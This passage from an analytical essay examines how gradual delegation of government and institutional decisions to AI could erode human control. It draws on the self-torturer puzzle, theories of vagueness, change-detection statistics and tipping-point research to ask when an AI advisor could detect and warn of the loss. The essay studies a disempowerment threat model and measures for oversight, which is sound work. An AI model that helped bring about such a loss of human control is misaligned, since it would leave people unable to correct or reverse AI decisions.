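Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, so a record of what he said at other times would be irrelevant to him. This objection is somewhat convincing for pain but barely for influence, because people want influence for what it lets them do. More intelligence, memory and patience should therefore help a good deal in recognizing losses that happen in small steps. Many delegations aren't hard to notice anyway. For example, a ministry that hands its benefit claims to an AI system will have signed a dated contract.

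### Steps worth taking one at a time

Suppose people can still reverse 10,000 of a government's decisions, and each delegation to AI makes 1 percent of the remaining ones irreversible. After *n* delegations, 10,000 × 0.99^*n* are still reversible.

| Delegations so far | Decisions people can still reverse | Share of the original | Lost in the next delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 100 |
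| 69 | 4,998 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 3,660 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 1,340 | 13% | 13 |

Each delegation causes a smaller absolute loss than the one before, so an advisor that counted only the decisions at stake would rate the 201st as far milder than the first.

Suppose each delegation saves $10 million a year. An advisor asked only about the next one would say that it saves $10 million a year and leaves people able to reverse 99 percent of the decisions they could reverse before it. The advisor could give that answer 200 times and be right each time. If asked about all 200 delegations together, it would say that they save $2 billion a year and leave people able to reverse 13 percent of the original decisions. A more capable advisor would give the same two answers, because both are already correct.

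Reporting what a step does isn't the same as recommending it, though, and there is a good argument that the advisor should recommend against at least one step even when it considers each in isolation. A blog post, *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), points out that if a hundred equal increases in pain are together not worth the money, then on average each increase isn't worth its share of the money. For the government, let *v*(*n*) be the yearly sum that people think their remaining control is worth after *n* delegations. The total loss is the sum of the single losses:

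*v*(0) − *v*(200) = [*v*(0) − *v*(1)] + [*v*(1) − *v*(2)] + … + [*v*(199) − *v*(200)]

If people would rather have their original control than $2 billion a year, the left side is more than $2 billion. At least one of the 200 terms on the right must then be more than $10 million, so that delegation is a bad deal on its own.

The proof assumes that every level of control has a definite value to people. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that many real aims don't work like this. Someone who wants a relatively pain-free life, or wants to write a good book, has what they call a vague project, which no single moment completes or ruins. They argue that the self-torturer must stop before the last setting, but that he is permitted to turn the dial in any single choice considered on its own. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their argument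 doesn't extend to most vague projects and doesn't work for the self-torturer either.

An advisor can act sensibly without knowing whether a large enough benefit could always make up for losing some control, because either way it has to consider the whole series of delegations. If a benefit could always make up for the loss, the advisor needs to know how the benefit required changes across the series before it can tell which delegation isn't worth making. If not, the advisor can object only by judging the series as a whole.

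Whether the next step is worth taking also depends on whether it will be the last. The self-torturer prefers stopping at setting 1 to stopping at setting 0, but this matters only if he is going to stop. An advisor that knew its principal well might answer that the step is worth taking if it is the last, but that the principal has already said this about 99 earlier steps.

Tenenbaum and Raffman consider two hypotheses about smoking. In the first, each cigarette does a little damage that accumulates. In the second, each carries a small, independent chance of causing a harmful mutation. Delegation could work in the second way too. Suppose each delegation has a 1 percent chance of ending people's control and otherwise does no harm. The chance that they still have control is then 37 percent after 100 delegations and 13 percent after 200, the same figures as before. But an advisor that tracked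 people's influence would see no decline until the day they lost it. To warn them in time, it would have to estimate the risk of each delegation and calculate the combined risk beforehand.

### Choosing where to stop

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and stick to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how the philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar view. Someone who changes the plan whenever one more step looks attractive will end up somewhere he regrets, and a rational planner takes that future regret into account. People can also make it harder to change their minds. For instance, someone who keeps failing to save might join a pension scheme that requires a month's notice to leave.

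The difficulty comes when the self-torturer reaches the setting where he planned to stop. If it is 15, then setting 16 feels the same and pays another $10,000, so he has as good a reason to continue as before. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, therefore considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that anyone needs a fixed stopping point. If you break off from an important memo to browse the web, you have to stop browsing in time to finish the memo, but you needn't decide on the exact second in advance. This seems right for one person with a memo, but a government can hardly tell thousands of officials to stop in good time without saying when.

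Suppose a legislature requires that people be able to reverse at least 80 percent of the original 10,000 decisions. In the example, 22 delegations leave 80.2 percent reversible, and a 23rd would leave 79.4 percent. That drop changes nothing important. Some department will ask for an exception, and an advisor who looked only at the exception would have to agree that it was harmless.

The limit is arbitrary because 78 or 82 percent would have served about as well. But without a limit, the same reasoning would justify going to 13 percent and beyond. Voting ages are arbitrary in the same way, yet few people conclude that there should be no minimum age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that people judge a precise version of a vague term by whether it is simple, fruitful and close to existing usage, since they can't establish that it is the true one. An advisor could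 help by working out how much margin each proposed limit leaves before the damage becomes serious. Once the legislature has set the limit, the advisor should object to any delegation that would cross it, however harmless it looks.

### A loss with no sharp boundary

Epistemicists hold that one particular delegation ends human control, but that nobody can know which. Williamson defends this view in *Vagueness* (1994), where he maintains that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. Part of his explanation is that knowledge requires a margin for error, so you can know that a country is still under human control only if a country with one more delegation would be too. A country one delegation short of the boundary fails this condition, so a correct verdict about it would be luck.

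A superhuman advisor might have a much smaller margin for error than people do. It still couldn't identify the exact delegation at which the loss occurs, because on Williamson's account the boundary depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the words, in a way no one can fully work out.

Supervaluationists think there is no fact about which delegation ended human control. On their view, usage permits many precise meanings of a vague term, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Every precise meaning of "human control" puts its end at some delegation, so it is true that some delegation ended it, but this is not true of any particular delegation. If they are right, an AI advisor could not identify the delegation that ended human control, however intelligent it was.

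Philosophers have argued about how an omniscient being would handle the forced march. Williamson argued that even if vagueness isn't ignorance, omniscient speakers who were all cooperative and equally cautious would stop answering "yes" at the same item. Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, defended the opposite view from the supervaluationist side, arguing that such a speaker's "yes" would change gradually and not stop at a precise point. An AI advisor has an easier task because it can say more than yes or no. It could tell a government that people can still reverse 45 percent of the decisions they once could, and that it is unclear whether this still counts as human control.

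An AI advisor shouldn't call a case unclear too quickly. Some cases seem borderline only because the observer lacks the right test. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. Likewise, whether a town hall can still write its own budget may seem like a matter of opinion until someone tests it by asking the staff to write one.

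Epistemicists and supervaluationists agree about clear cases. A million grains make a heap, and a population that can't reverse any decision has lost control. An advisor could recognize a clear case even though the boundary is vague, but waiting for one could greatly delay its warning. Suppose everyone agrees that control is intact while people can reverse at least 70 percent of the decisions and gone once they can reverse less than 20 percent. The unclear stretch then runs from about the 36th delegation to the 160th, which is more than twelve years at ten delegations a year.

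The advisor can warn that the series leads to a clear loss while control is still clearly intact, and the warning doesn't have to contain a vague word. *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* argues that people care about the amount of pain, whatever they call it. It would be odd to mind going from 19 to 25 units of pain more than going from 0 to 19 just because "relatively pain-free" stops applying somewhere between 19 and 25. The same seems true of most losses of influence.

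Voting rules are an exception because they create sharp boundaries that anyone can calculate. The committee of five crossed one when an AI system replaced a third human member, leaving humans in the minority. An advisor should look for other steps like that.

### When many parties take the steps

Quinn's puzzle only partly fits disempowerment. The self-torturer alone controls the dial, keeps the money and suffers the pain, whereas many separate organisations make the delegations that add up to disempowerment. Parfit's torturers are a closer match. If 200 agencies each make one of the delegations in the example and ask their own honest advisors about it, each learns that people will still be able to reverse 99 percent of the decisions they could reverse before. Because each agency makes only one delegation, none has a series to ask about, and an agency that chooses a stopping point for itself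 doesn't restrain the others.

Part of the remedy is to count the effects on everyone. Parfit's example is a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them would complain about two seconds, but together they lose more than half an hour. An advisor could easily do this sum for a delegation if asked.

Adding up small effects doesn't help when the outcome would happen anyway. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither shooter made a difference. Similarly, an advisor could truthfully tell a firm that a competitor will automate the work if the firm doesn't, so holding back would preserve nobody's influence. Parfit thought people should also ask whether their act is one of a set that together does harm. For delegation, a legislature or regulator would probably have to ask that question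 on behalf of all the firms at once. Greenblatt's proposal that people ask where a way of governing a country would lead also considers many acts together, so the puzzle doesn't refute it, but the advisor has to know what everyone else is delegating.

The steps also differ in size, which should make the loss easier to recognize. Fifty delegations of 1 percent and one of 40 percent leave people with 36 percent of their original decisions, almost the same as 100 delegations of 1 percent. Even an advisor that judged every step in isolation would probably object to the 40 percent step. But an organization could divide that step into 51 steps of 1 percent, either on purpose or because large projects usually proceed in stages, and this advisor would then find no step to object to.

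Unlike the self-torturer, governments can often undo early delegations by cancelling a contract or rehiring staff. But they have no weekly trial. A country can't briefly try having only 13 percent of its decisions reversible and then go back, so it has to rely on a forecast, which is very sensitive to the size of the steps. After 200 delegations, people keep 37 percent of decisions if each delegation removes half a percent of those remaining, 13 percent if each removes 1 percent, and less than 2 percent if each removes 2 percent.

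## How long does a slow decline take to show in the data?

A slow decline is easier to see when the present is compared with a year long past than with last month, but an advisor has to wait for those years to pass. Statisticians can calculate the wait for simple cases. They call the problem sequential change detection, and it comes from the factories of the 1920s and 1930s, where inspectors wanted to know as soon as possible when a machine had started making worse parts.

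Suppose an advisor reads an indicator of effective influence once a month. The readings scatter around a normal level even when nothing is happening, and their standard deviation (SD) gives the typical size of the scatter. The level drops in some unknown month and stays down. After each reading, the advisor has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The oldest rule, Walter Shewhart's, raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier readings, much like an advisor that judges every delegation on its own, and it is very slow to detect small changes. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared it with rules that keep a weighted average of past readings, setting every rule to give one false alarm per 500 readings. Shewhart's rule took an average of 374 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation,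 while the averaging rule with the longest memory took 77.

The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") rule also uses past readings. To watch for a drop of a quarter of an SD, the advisor gives each month's reading a score of 0.25*x* − 0.03125, where *x* is the number of SDs by which the reading is below normal. A reading half an SD below normal scores about +0.09, and a normal one scores about −0.03. (The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is if the drop has happened than if it hasn't.) The advisor adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total keeps falling back to zero until the drop happens, then rises by about 0.03 a month on average.

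The threshold determines how often the advisor gives false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, a change too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it would already have given a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, because the average delay with a threshold of 2 is more than 200 readings if the running total is zero when the shift happens.

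### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any rule can work. If γ is the average time between false alarms and *I* is the information that each reading carries about the change, then for very large γ the delay is at least about

ln(γ) / *I*

For CUSUM, *I* is the average monthly rise in the total after the change. When the readings follow a normal distribution and shift by δ SDs, *I* equals δ²/2, so a shift half as large carries a quarter of the information. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) recounts that Lorden showed CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer, and that George Moustakides later proved CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false alarm rate. Even a superhuman advisor, working from the same readings with the same rate of false alarms, could not achieve a shorter average delay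 in the worst case.

"Worst case" means that the change starts at the moment when it takes longest to detect. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, other rules detect the change somewhat faster when it comes late. An advisor with some reason to expect the change in a particular year can also use that knowledge, but it comes from outside the series.

For a drop of a quarter of an SD and one false alarm per 1,000 months, ln(γ)/*I* comes to 6.91/0.03125, or 221 months. That is much too pessimistic, because the formula describes how the delay grows when false alarms are extremely rare and can be far off at ordinary rates. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2015), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give exact expressions for CUSUM with continuous readings, where *h* is the threshold:

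γ = (2/δ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/δ²)(e^−*h* + *h* − 1)

Here 2/δ² is 32 and a threshold of about 3.58 gives γ = 1,000, so the delay is 32 × 2.61, or about 83 months. Taking readings monthly changes this very little. Lucas and Saccucci's figure of 77 is similar because their rule detects shifts in both directions, so one false alarm per 500 readings is roughly one per 1,000 in each direction.

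| Average months between false alarms | Shortest average delay, in months |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 153 |
| 100,000 | 226 |

Once false alarms are rare enough, each further tenfold cut in them adds about 74 months to the detection delay, as Lorden's formula predicts. So an advisor can make false alarms very rare and still detect the decline eventually. But to detect such a small drop within a few months, it would have to accept more than one false alarm a year or find better data.

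### Many indicators at once

Gradual disempowerment is supposed to affect the economy, culture and the state together, so an advisor has more indicators to watch. Suppose sixteen indicators all drop by a quarter of a standard deviation (SD) in the same month and their noise is independent. Their average has a quarter of the scatter of a single indicator, so it drops by one of its own SDs. The shortest delay in detecting the drop is then about 10.5 months, compared with 83 months for a single indicator.

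Shared noise removes most of this advantage. A recession or a bitter election can move many social indicators in the same direction for reasons unrelated to AI. If every pair of the sixteen indicators has a correlation of 0.3, together they carry as much information as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.3), or about three, independent ones, and the delay is 39 months. Adding more indicators with the same correlation hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones, and the delay would still be 36 months. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same pattern for dependent sources in general and called the upper limits on their precision "remarkably low".

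Pooling also works best if the indicators move together. But the loss might start in one sector, and the others might follow years later or not at all. Zhang and colleagues study how to detect the first change among several series when the observer doesn't know where it will occur. They prove that the worst-case delay can't be shorter than for a single series, however many series are monitored. In practice it can be longer. An advisor that ran a separate alarm on each of the sixteen indicators would have to make each one produce false alarms about one-sixteenth as often to keep the same overall rate. If only one indicator dropped, the delay would be about 167 months, twice as long as for someone who knew which indicator to monitor.

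### A steady decline

A sudden drop is a convenient case for the mathematics, but a gradual loss would look more like a slope. Atmospheric scientists have a formula for slopes because they needed to know how long to keep measuring ozone and ultraviolet radiation before they could confirm a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give the number of years of monthly data as

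*n* = [(3.3σ/ω) · √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, ω is the trend per year, and φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. After *n* years, a test that mistakes noise for a trend about 5 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real trend. The 3.3 is the trend's distance from zero in standard errors. Two standard errors is the threshold for counting the trend as real, and about 1.3 more raises the chance of passing that threshold to 90 percent.

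The correlation matters because noise that persists from month to month can look like a trend. For an indicator that runs from 0 to 100, with σ = 2 points, φ = 0.6 and a decline of half a point a year, the formula gives 8.9 years (Weatherhead and colleagues' more exact table gives 8.6). An advisor that overlooked the correlation would calculate only 5.6 years and would overstate the certainty of any trend it found.

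A slower decline takes longer to find, but not in proportion. If the decline is ten times slower, detection takes 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as long, so less has gone by then. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people can't recover once the indicator has fallen by 20 points:

| Decline, points a year | Years to detect | Points lost by then | Years left before 20 are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
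| 0.1 | 25.9 | 2.6 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 2 |

This supports Davidson's expectation that people could respond to a slow loss as it happens. A slower decline takes longer to detect, but it delays the point of no return by even more. If rebuilding the institutions takes eight years, a warning about the decline of half a point a year comes in plenty of time, while a warning about the decline of five points a year comes about six years too late.

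The slow decline's advantage depends on the point of no return coming at a certain depth of loss. If it came at a certain date instead, for example because machines would make up most of the army ten years after the decline began, the slow decline would leave about one year between detection and that date, and the fast one about eight. People also live with an undetected slow decline for longer. If one point lost for one year counts as one point-year, they lose about 20 point-years before the data show the slow decline and about 9 before the data show the fast one.

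The test is also meant to be run only once. An advisor that reran it every year on a healthy society would eventually find a decline by chance, so it would need a stricter standard and would have to wait longer than the table suggests.

### What could make the wait longer

All of these figures assume that the indicator follows effective influence, which is hard to ensure, and that the noise stays as it was. Cohn and Lins (2005) point out in *Naturally Trendy* that people rarely argue about the size of a trend in river flow or temperature. They argue about whether it is significant, which depends on subjective assumptions about the process that produces the noise. If an indicator naturally wanders for decades at a time, nine years of decline is weak evidence of a lasting trend. An advisor might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a correct warning because the trend temporarily reverses.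 Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that the temperature record since 1850 clearly shows warming but contains downward stretches of 10 to 15 years.

Even the expected wait is uncertain at the start. Weatherhead and colleagues apply the formula to an ozone record from Tateno, Japan, and get a wait of about 14 years. With only two years of data to estimate φ, the 95 percent interval would run from 9 to 20 years.

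Changes in how data are collected also make trends harder to detect. If an instrument is replaced halfway through a record and nobody knows how much the readings jumped, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that finding the trend takes roughly 50 percent longer. Ignoring the jump is worse, since it can create a false trend or hide a true one. Social statistics have this problem whenever an agency rewords a survey or redefines an occupation, and AI gives agencies good reasons to do both. Agencies can measure the jump by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, which is cheap but has to be planned before the switch.

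The CUSUM calculation treats the normal level as known exactly, but an advisor would often know only that it lies within some range. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a lower bound on the delay in such cases. The bound depends on the distance from the new state to the nearest state that could still be normal. If the normal level could be anywhere within 0.15 SD of the best estimate, a drop of 0.25 SD from that estimate is only 0.1 SD outside the normal range, and the delay rises from 83 months to about 243 (20 years). A drop of 0.1 SD would stay inside the range and could not be detected however long the advisor waited.

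### What a better advisor could do

A superhuman advisor can't extract information that the readings don't contain, but it could get better readings. More frequent readings often help little. For the half-point decline, reading the indicator every week instead of every month would cut the wait only from 8.9 years to 8.8 if the noise is a real fluctuation that lasts for weeks. If the noise comes from small survey samples, surveying more people helps much more, and halving σ would cut the wait to 5.6 years.

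An AI advisor could also subtract noise whose source it knows. Suppose the business cycle moves two hiring indicators together, with a correlation of 0.8, but only the first covers jobs that AI could take over. Subtracting 0.8 times the second indicator from the first would leave 60 percent of the first's scatter. A drop of a quarter of an SD in the first indicator would then take about 41 months to detect instead of 83.

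Climate science shows that good models can help researchers detect a slow change early. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues asked when scientists could have detected climate change with today's models and observing network. Santer told KEYT, a Californian television station, that they could have done so within 25 years of the start of monitoring in 1860. The early signal was a cooling of the stratosphere, which looks very different from the effects of the sun or of volcanic eruptions such as Krakatoa's. Warming lower down, where natural and human effects are more alike, stood out only in the second half of the twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. The stratospheric signal would therefore have been detectable more than half a century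 earlier.

Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change now detectable from any single day of weather*, used climate models to learn which global weather pattern accompanies a warmer planet, then looked for that pattern in observations. They could detect climate change from any single year of data since 1999 and from any single day since early 2012, although it takes decades to show in local weather.

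An advisor that knew the corresponding pattern for disempowerment could combine thousands of weak signs in the same way and might need far less time than the examples above. But climate researchers can simulate a world without human emissions, and the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat dates from the mid-nineteenth century. Nobody has a comparable model of how a society behaves with and without AI taking over its decisions. Superhuman advisors can reasonably be expected to do better than today's social scientists, but with a wrong model they would confidently look for the wrong pattern.

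Experiments, such as the proposed test of sending supervisors some decisions that they ought to flag, are probably the most dependable improvement. If supervisors used to catch 90 percent of planted errors and now catch 60 percent, each planted error carries about 0.31 units of information about the change, ten times as much as a monthly reading in the first example. An advisor can also plant fifty in a week, so it could detect in days a decline that would take years to detect from ordinary records. This doesn't require an especially intelligent advisor, but it works only where someone can set the test, such as in a hospital or a benefits office.

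Confirming a decline doesn't establish its cause. If town councils reject fewer AI-drafted budgets every year, the test can show that the fall is more than noise, but the drafts may simply have improved. To attribute the fall to a loss of control, an advisor would need a measurement that should come out differently under the two explanations, as Santer and colleagues had in the stratosphere. Planted errors could also provide one here, because councillors who are still in control should keep catching bad drafts even if they see fewer of them.

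An advisor that detects a decline still can't tell where it will end. By the time it could typically confirm a loss of half a point a year, its estimate of the rate would range from about 0.2 to 0.8 points a year. If the limit is a loss of 20 points and 4.4 are already gone, the remaining 15.6 would last between 19 and 79 years, even if the decline is steady.

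## Is there a point of no return, and would anything announce it?

The 20-point limit in that calculation was only an assumption. An advisor to a real society would have to find out whether a limit exists, because a warning can be "in time" only if there is a deadline. If people could always recover lost influence with the same effort, a late warning would still be useful, though they would lose some years of influence before it came. A deadline exists only if recovery gets harder as the loss goes on, until it becomes impossible or too hard for anyone to attempt.

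Moon and Boudreaux note that, according to several theories, people could lose the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to take decisions back from AI systems. Skills fade without practice, as researchers have already found among doctors who use AI, but people can relearn them as long as somebody can still teach them. Institutions take longer to rebuild. A civil service depends on career paths and habits of cooperation that nobody has fully written down, so hiring thousands of capable people isn't enough to recreate one. Losing bargaining power may be the worst loss, because people need it to insist on rebuilding the rest. Officials can stop a government that needs them by going on strike, but a government can keep running through a strike once AI systems do their work.

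In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the process would end with a single coalition deciding everything. People might lose the ability to turn back long before then.

### Tipping points, smooth declines and ratchets

A shallow lake is a standard example of a tipping point. Water plants help keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As fertiliser washes in from farms, the lake stays clear for a long time, then quickly turns murky. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that clearing the lake again typically requires reducing the fertiliser to well below its level just before the change.

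Human influence could tip in a similar way. A ministry consults its analysts because they are good, and the work keeps their skills sharp. Suppose it replaces them once AI costs half as much as they do. If the price of AI later rises back above that level, the ministry still won't rehire until AI costs more than recruiting, training and paying a new team.

A smooth decline has no point of no return, because losing some control doesn't cause further losses. If a council hands one more task to AI each year and could take back any of them with the same effort, reversing the decline takes more work each year but remains possible.

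In a ratchet, each step makes going back harder, though no single step changes everything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that technologies often become hard to abandon more because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate than because of technical superiority. Suppose a government could take benefit claims back from an AI system for $10 million today, but the cost rises by 20 percent a year as trained staff retire and other agencies build their own systems around the AI. A legislature willing to pay at most $50 million could go back at any time in the next 8.8 years, while one willing to pay $100 million would have 12.6 years. The point of no return therefore depends partly on how much people want their influence back, and nothing unusual may appear in the data when they pass it.

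### Critical slowing down

Some tipping points give signs in advance. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte et al., 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. A ball knocked from the middle of a bowl likewise takes longer to roll back as the bowl flattens. Ordinary disturbances happen all the time, so an observer can look for this slowing without disturbing the system. As recovery slows, each reading resembles the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the effects of successive shocks accumulate (higher variance).

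In the simplest version, the next deviation from normal is

*y*(*n* + 1) = α*y*(*n*) + σε(*n*)

Here ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets the size of the shocks, and α is the fraction of a deviation that remains one period later. The variance of *y* is σ²/(1 − α²). If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², and the time a shock takes to fade by half rises from one period to between six and seven. At the tipping point α reaches 1 and shocks no longer fade.

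This works well in some machines. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, detected that a flying drone was approaching instability as they progressively damaged its propeller blades. They also simulated a cart that balances a pole. When they doubled the force that tips the pole, it stayed upright with only tiny errors, but the autocorrelation of the motor's corrections rose from 0.74 to 0.79. When they tripled the force, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs.

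The simulated cart gave 100 readings a second, and an advisor to a society would have far fewer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 readings for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. By the standard used earlier for trends (3.3 standard errors), confirming a rise in α from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 64 readings before the change and 64 after it. With monthly data, that means a little over five years before and five years after. Confirming a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would take about 1,500 readings both before and after, or 126 years each. So an advisor relying on a monthly indicator would probably see the signs only when the tipping point was already close.

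### False alarms and missed collapses

Variance also rises if the shocks get bigger. If σ doubles while α stays at 0.5, the variance goes from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original σ², nearly the same increase as when α alone rises to 0.9. AI may well make markets and news more turbulent without weakening people's ability to recover from a shock. An advisor could tell the difference by also checking autocorrelation, unless the shocks themselves became more persistent too. Other false alarms are harder to avoid. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never tip.

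A system can also tip without showing the signs. A large shock can knock the ball out of a bowl that is as steep as ever, for instance if a war leads a government to hand its military command to AI within a month. Conditions can also change faster than the system can adjust, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. This may be more relevant to disempowerment, since AI improves within months while institutions take years to adapt. Researchers disagree about whether rate-induced tipping gives any warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down beforehand, while Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, think there could be signs. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that, in a simple ocean model, the usual indicators tended to raise alarms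 in runs that didn't tip.

Smooth declines and ratchets can also happen without any warning sign. An office that has automated its benefit claims may recover from a busy week faster than ever while its staff lose the ability to work without AI. An advisor looking for slower recovery would conclude that the office was getting more robust.

Even where a tipping point is plausible, its date is hard to estimate from the warning signs. Climate scientists worry that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north, could collapse. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, so researchers infer its earlier strength from sea surface temperatures. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used about 150 years of these temperature data, which they thought only "marginally fulfilled" the conditions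 for an early warning. According to *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), they estimated a collapse in 2057, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095.

*New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to a collapse simulated in a full climate model. Variance and autocorrelation fell over the long run as the collapse approached, and most 150-year stretches of data gave an inaccurate date for it. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) still used machine learning to estimate a date of about 2064 if current trends persist.

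Better indicators may help with some kinds of collapse. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, developed one that gave warning 77 years before a simulated collapse of the AMOC, a system of Atlantic Ocean currents. It also gave warning in four other simulations where outside conditions forced the collapse, but missed three rapid collapses caused by noise. The rule for predicting when a collapse would occur failed a blind test, so Herrera-Marín uses the indicator only to measure how close the system is to collapse.

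The signs may also fail to show what state the system will tip into. Lohmann (2025) argues in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* that the circulation might shut down in stages, which makes it hard to tell a partial collapse from a full one beforehand. Similarly, an advisor that saw institutions recovering more slowly might be unable to tell whether power was passing to a few people, as Davidson expects, or away from people altogether.

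Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls predicting human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem, because there are no earlier cases to test the method on. Predicting disempowerment by AI has the same problem.

### Has any society shown such signs?

Researchers have looked for critical slowing down in human systems, with mixed results. Scheffer and colleagues report that financial volatility sometimes rises before an abrupt change and sometimes falls unusually low. Traders also profit from any pattern they discover, which soon removes it. Dakos and colleagues reviewed about 20 years of real-world applications across many fields and found that most of the warning signs performed well. But researchers tend to choose cases where they already know something shifted, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often the signs appear when nothing is about to happen.

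The largest study of people has this weakness. Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, examined 9,401 pupils who gave up online maths practice and found warning signs beforehand in 88.2 percent of them. They didn't compare these pupils with ones who carried on. They also counted a pupil as showing signs if any of six indicators crossed its limit twice in a row, which could easily happen by chance in a long record. For 14.5 percent of pupils, all the signs came in the first half of the record, and 59 percent of those pupils later got better scores. An advisor that treated the signs as a warning of failure would have been wrong about most of that group.

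Even a flawless result would apply only to individual pupils. There seems to be no established case of a whole society showing critical slowing down before it lost influence over its institutions.

### Can a model supply the date?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates when the loss would become irreversible. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. In Sahoo's account, AI-run information systems make crises more vivid, so institutions delegate decisions to AI to respond faster. People then lose the capacity to decide without AI, which leads to more delegation. With the symbols slightly simplified, the model is

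*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − δ*D*(*t*) − *au*(*t*))

*D*(*t*) = *f*(*S*(*t*), 1/*C*(*t*))

*C* is people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, and *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI. *S* is how strongly AI amplifies crises, and *u* is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Delegation rises when crises become more vivid or capacity falls. Sahoo assumes that full delegation erodes capacity by 8 percent a year (δ) and disuse by another 9 percent (*a*), so people who delegate everything and never use their capacity lose 17 percent of what remains each year.

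Below some threshold, rebuilding takes more resources than institutions are willing to commit. Sahoo estimates that this point is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as registers where people can challenge AI decisions. With other loss rates, the estimate without safeguards ranges from 8 to 50 years.

Sahoo doesn't give the threshold's value, although the dates depend heavily on it. With full delegation and no practice, Sahoo's slow, baseline and fast settings correspond to yearly losses of 5, 17 and 30 percent:

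| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Years at 5% a year | Years at 17% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 27.0 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 16.1 | 8.4 |

Sahoo concludes that a threshold exists at all the rates tested, but the model assumes one. The equation for capacity also contains only losses, so capacity can never rise. If people also rebuilt 2 percent of their lost capacity each year, then even at the 17 percent rate, capacity would level off at 0.02/(0.17 + 0.02), or 10.5 percent of the original. It would never reach a threshold of 10 percent, though it would still fall below one of 25 percent.

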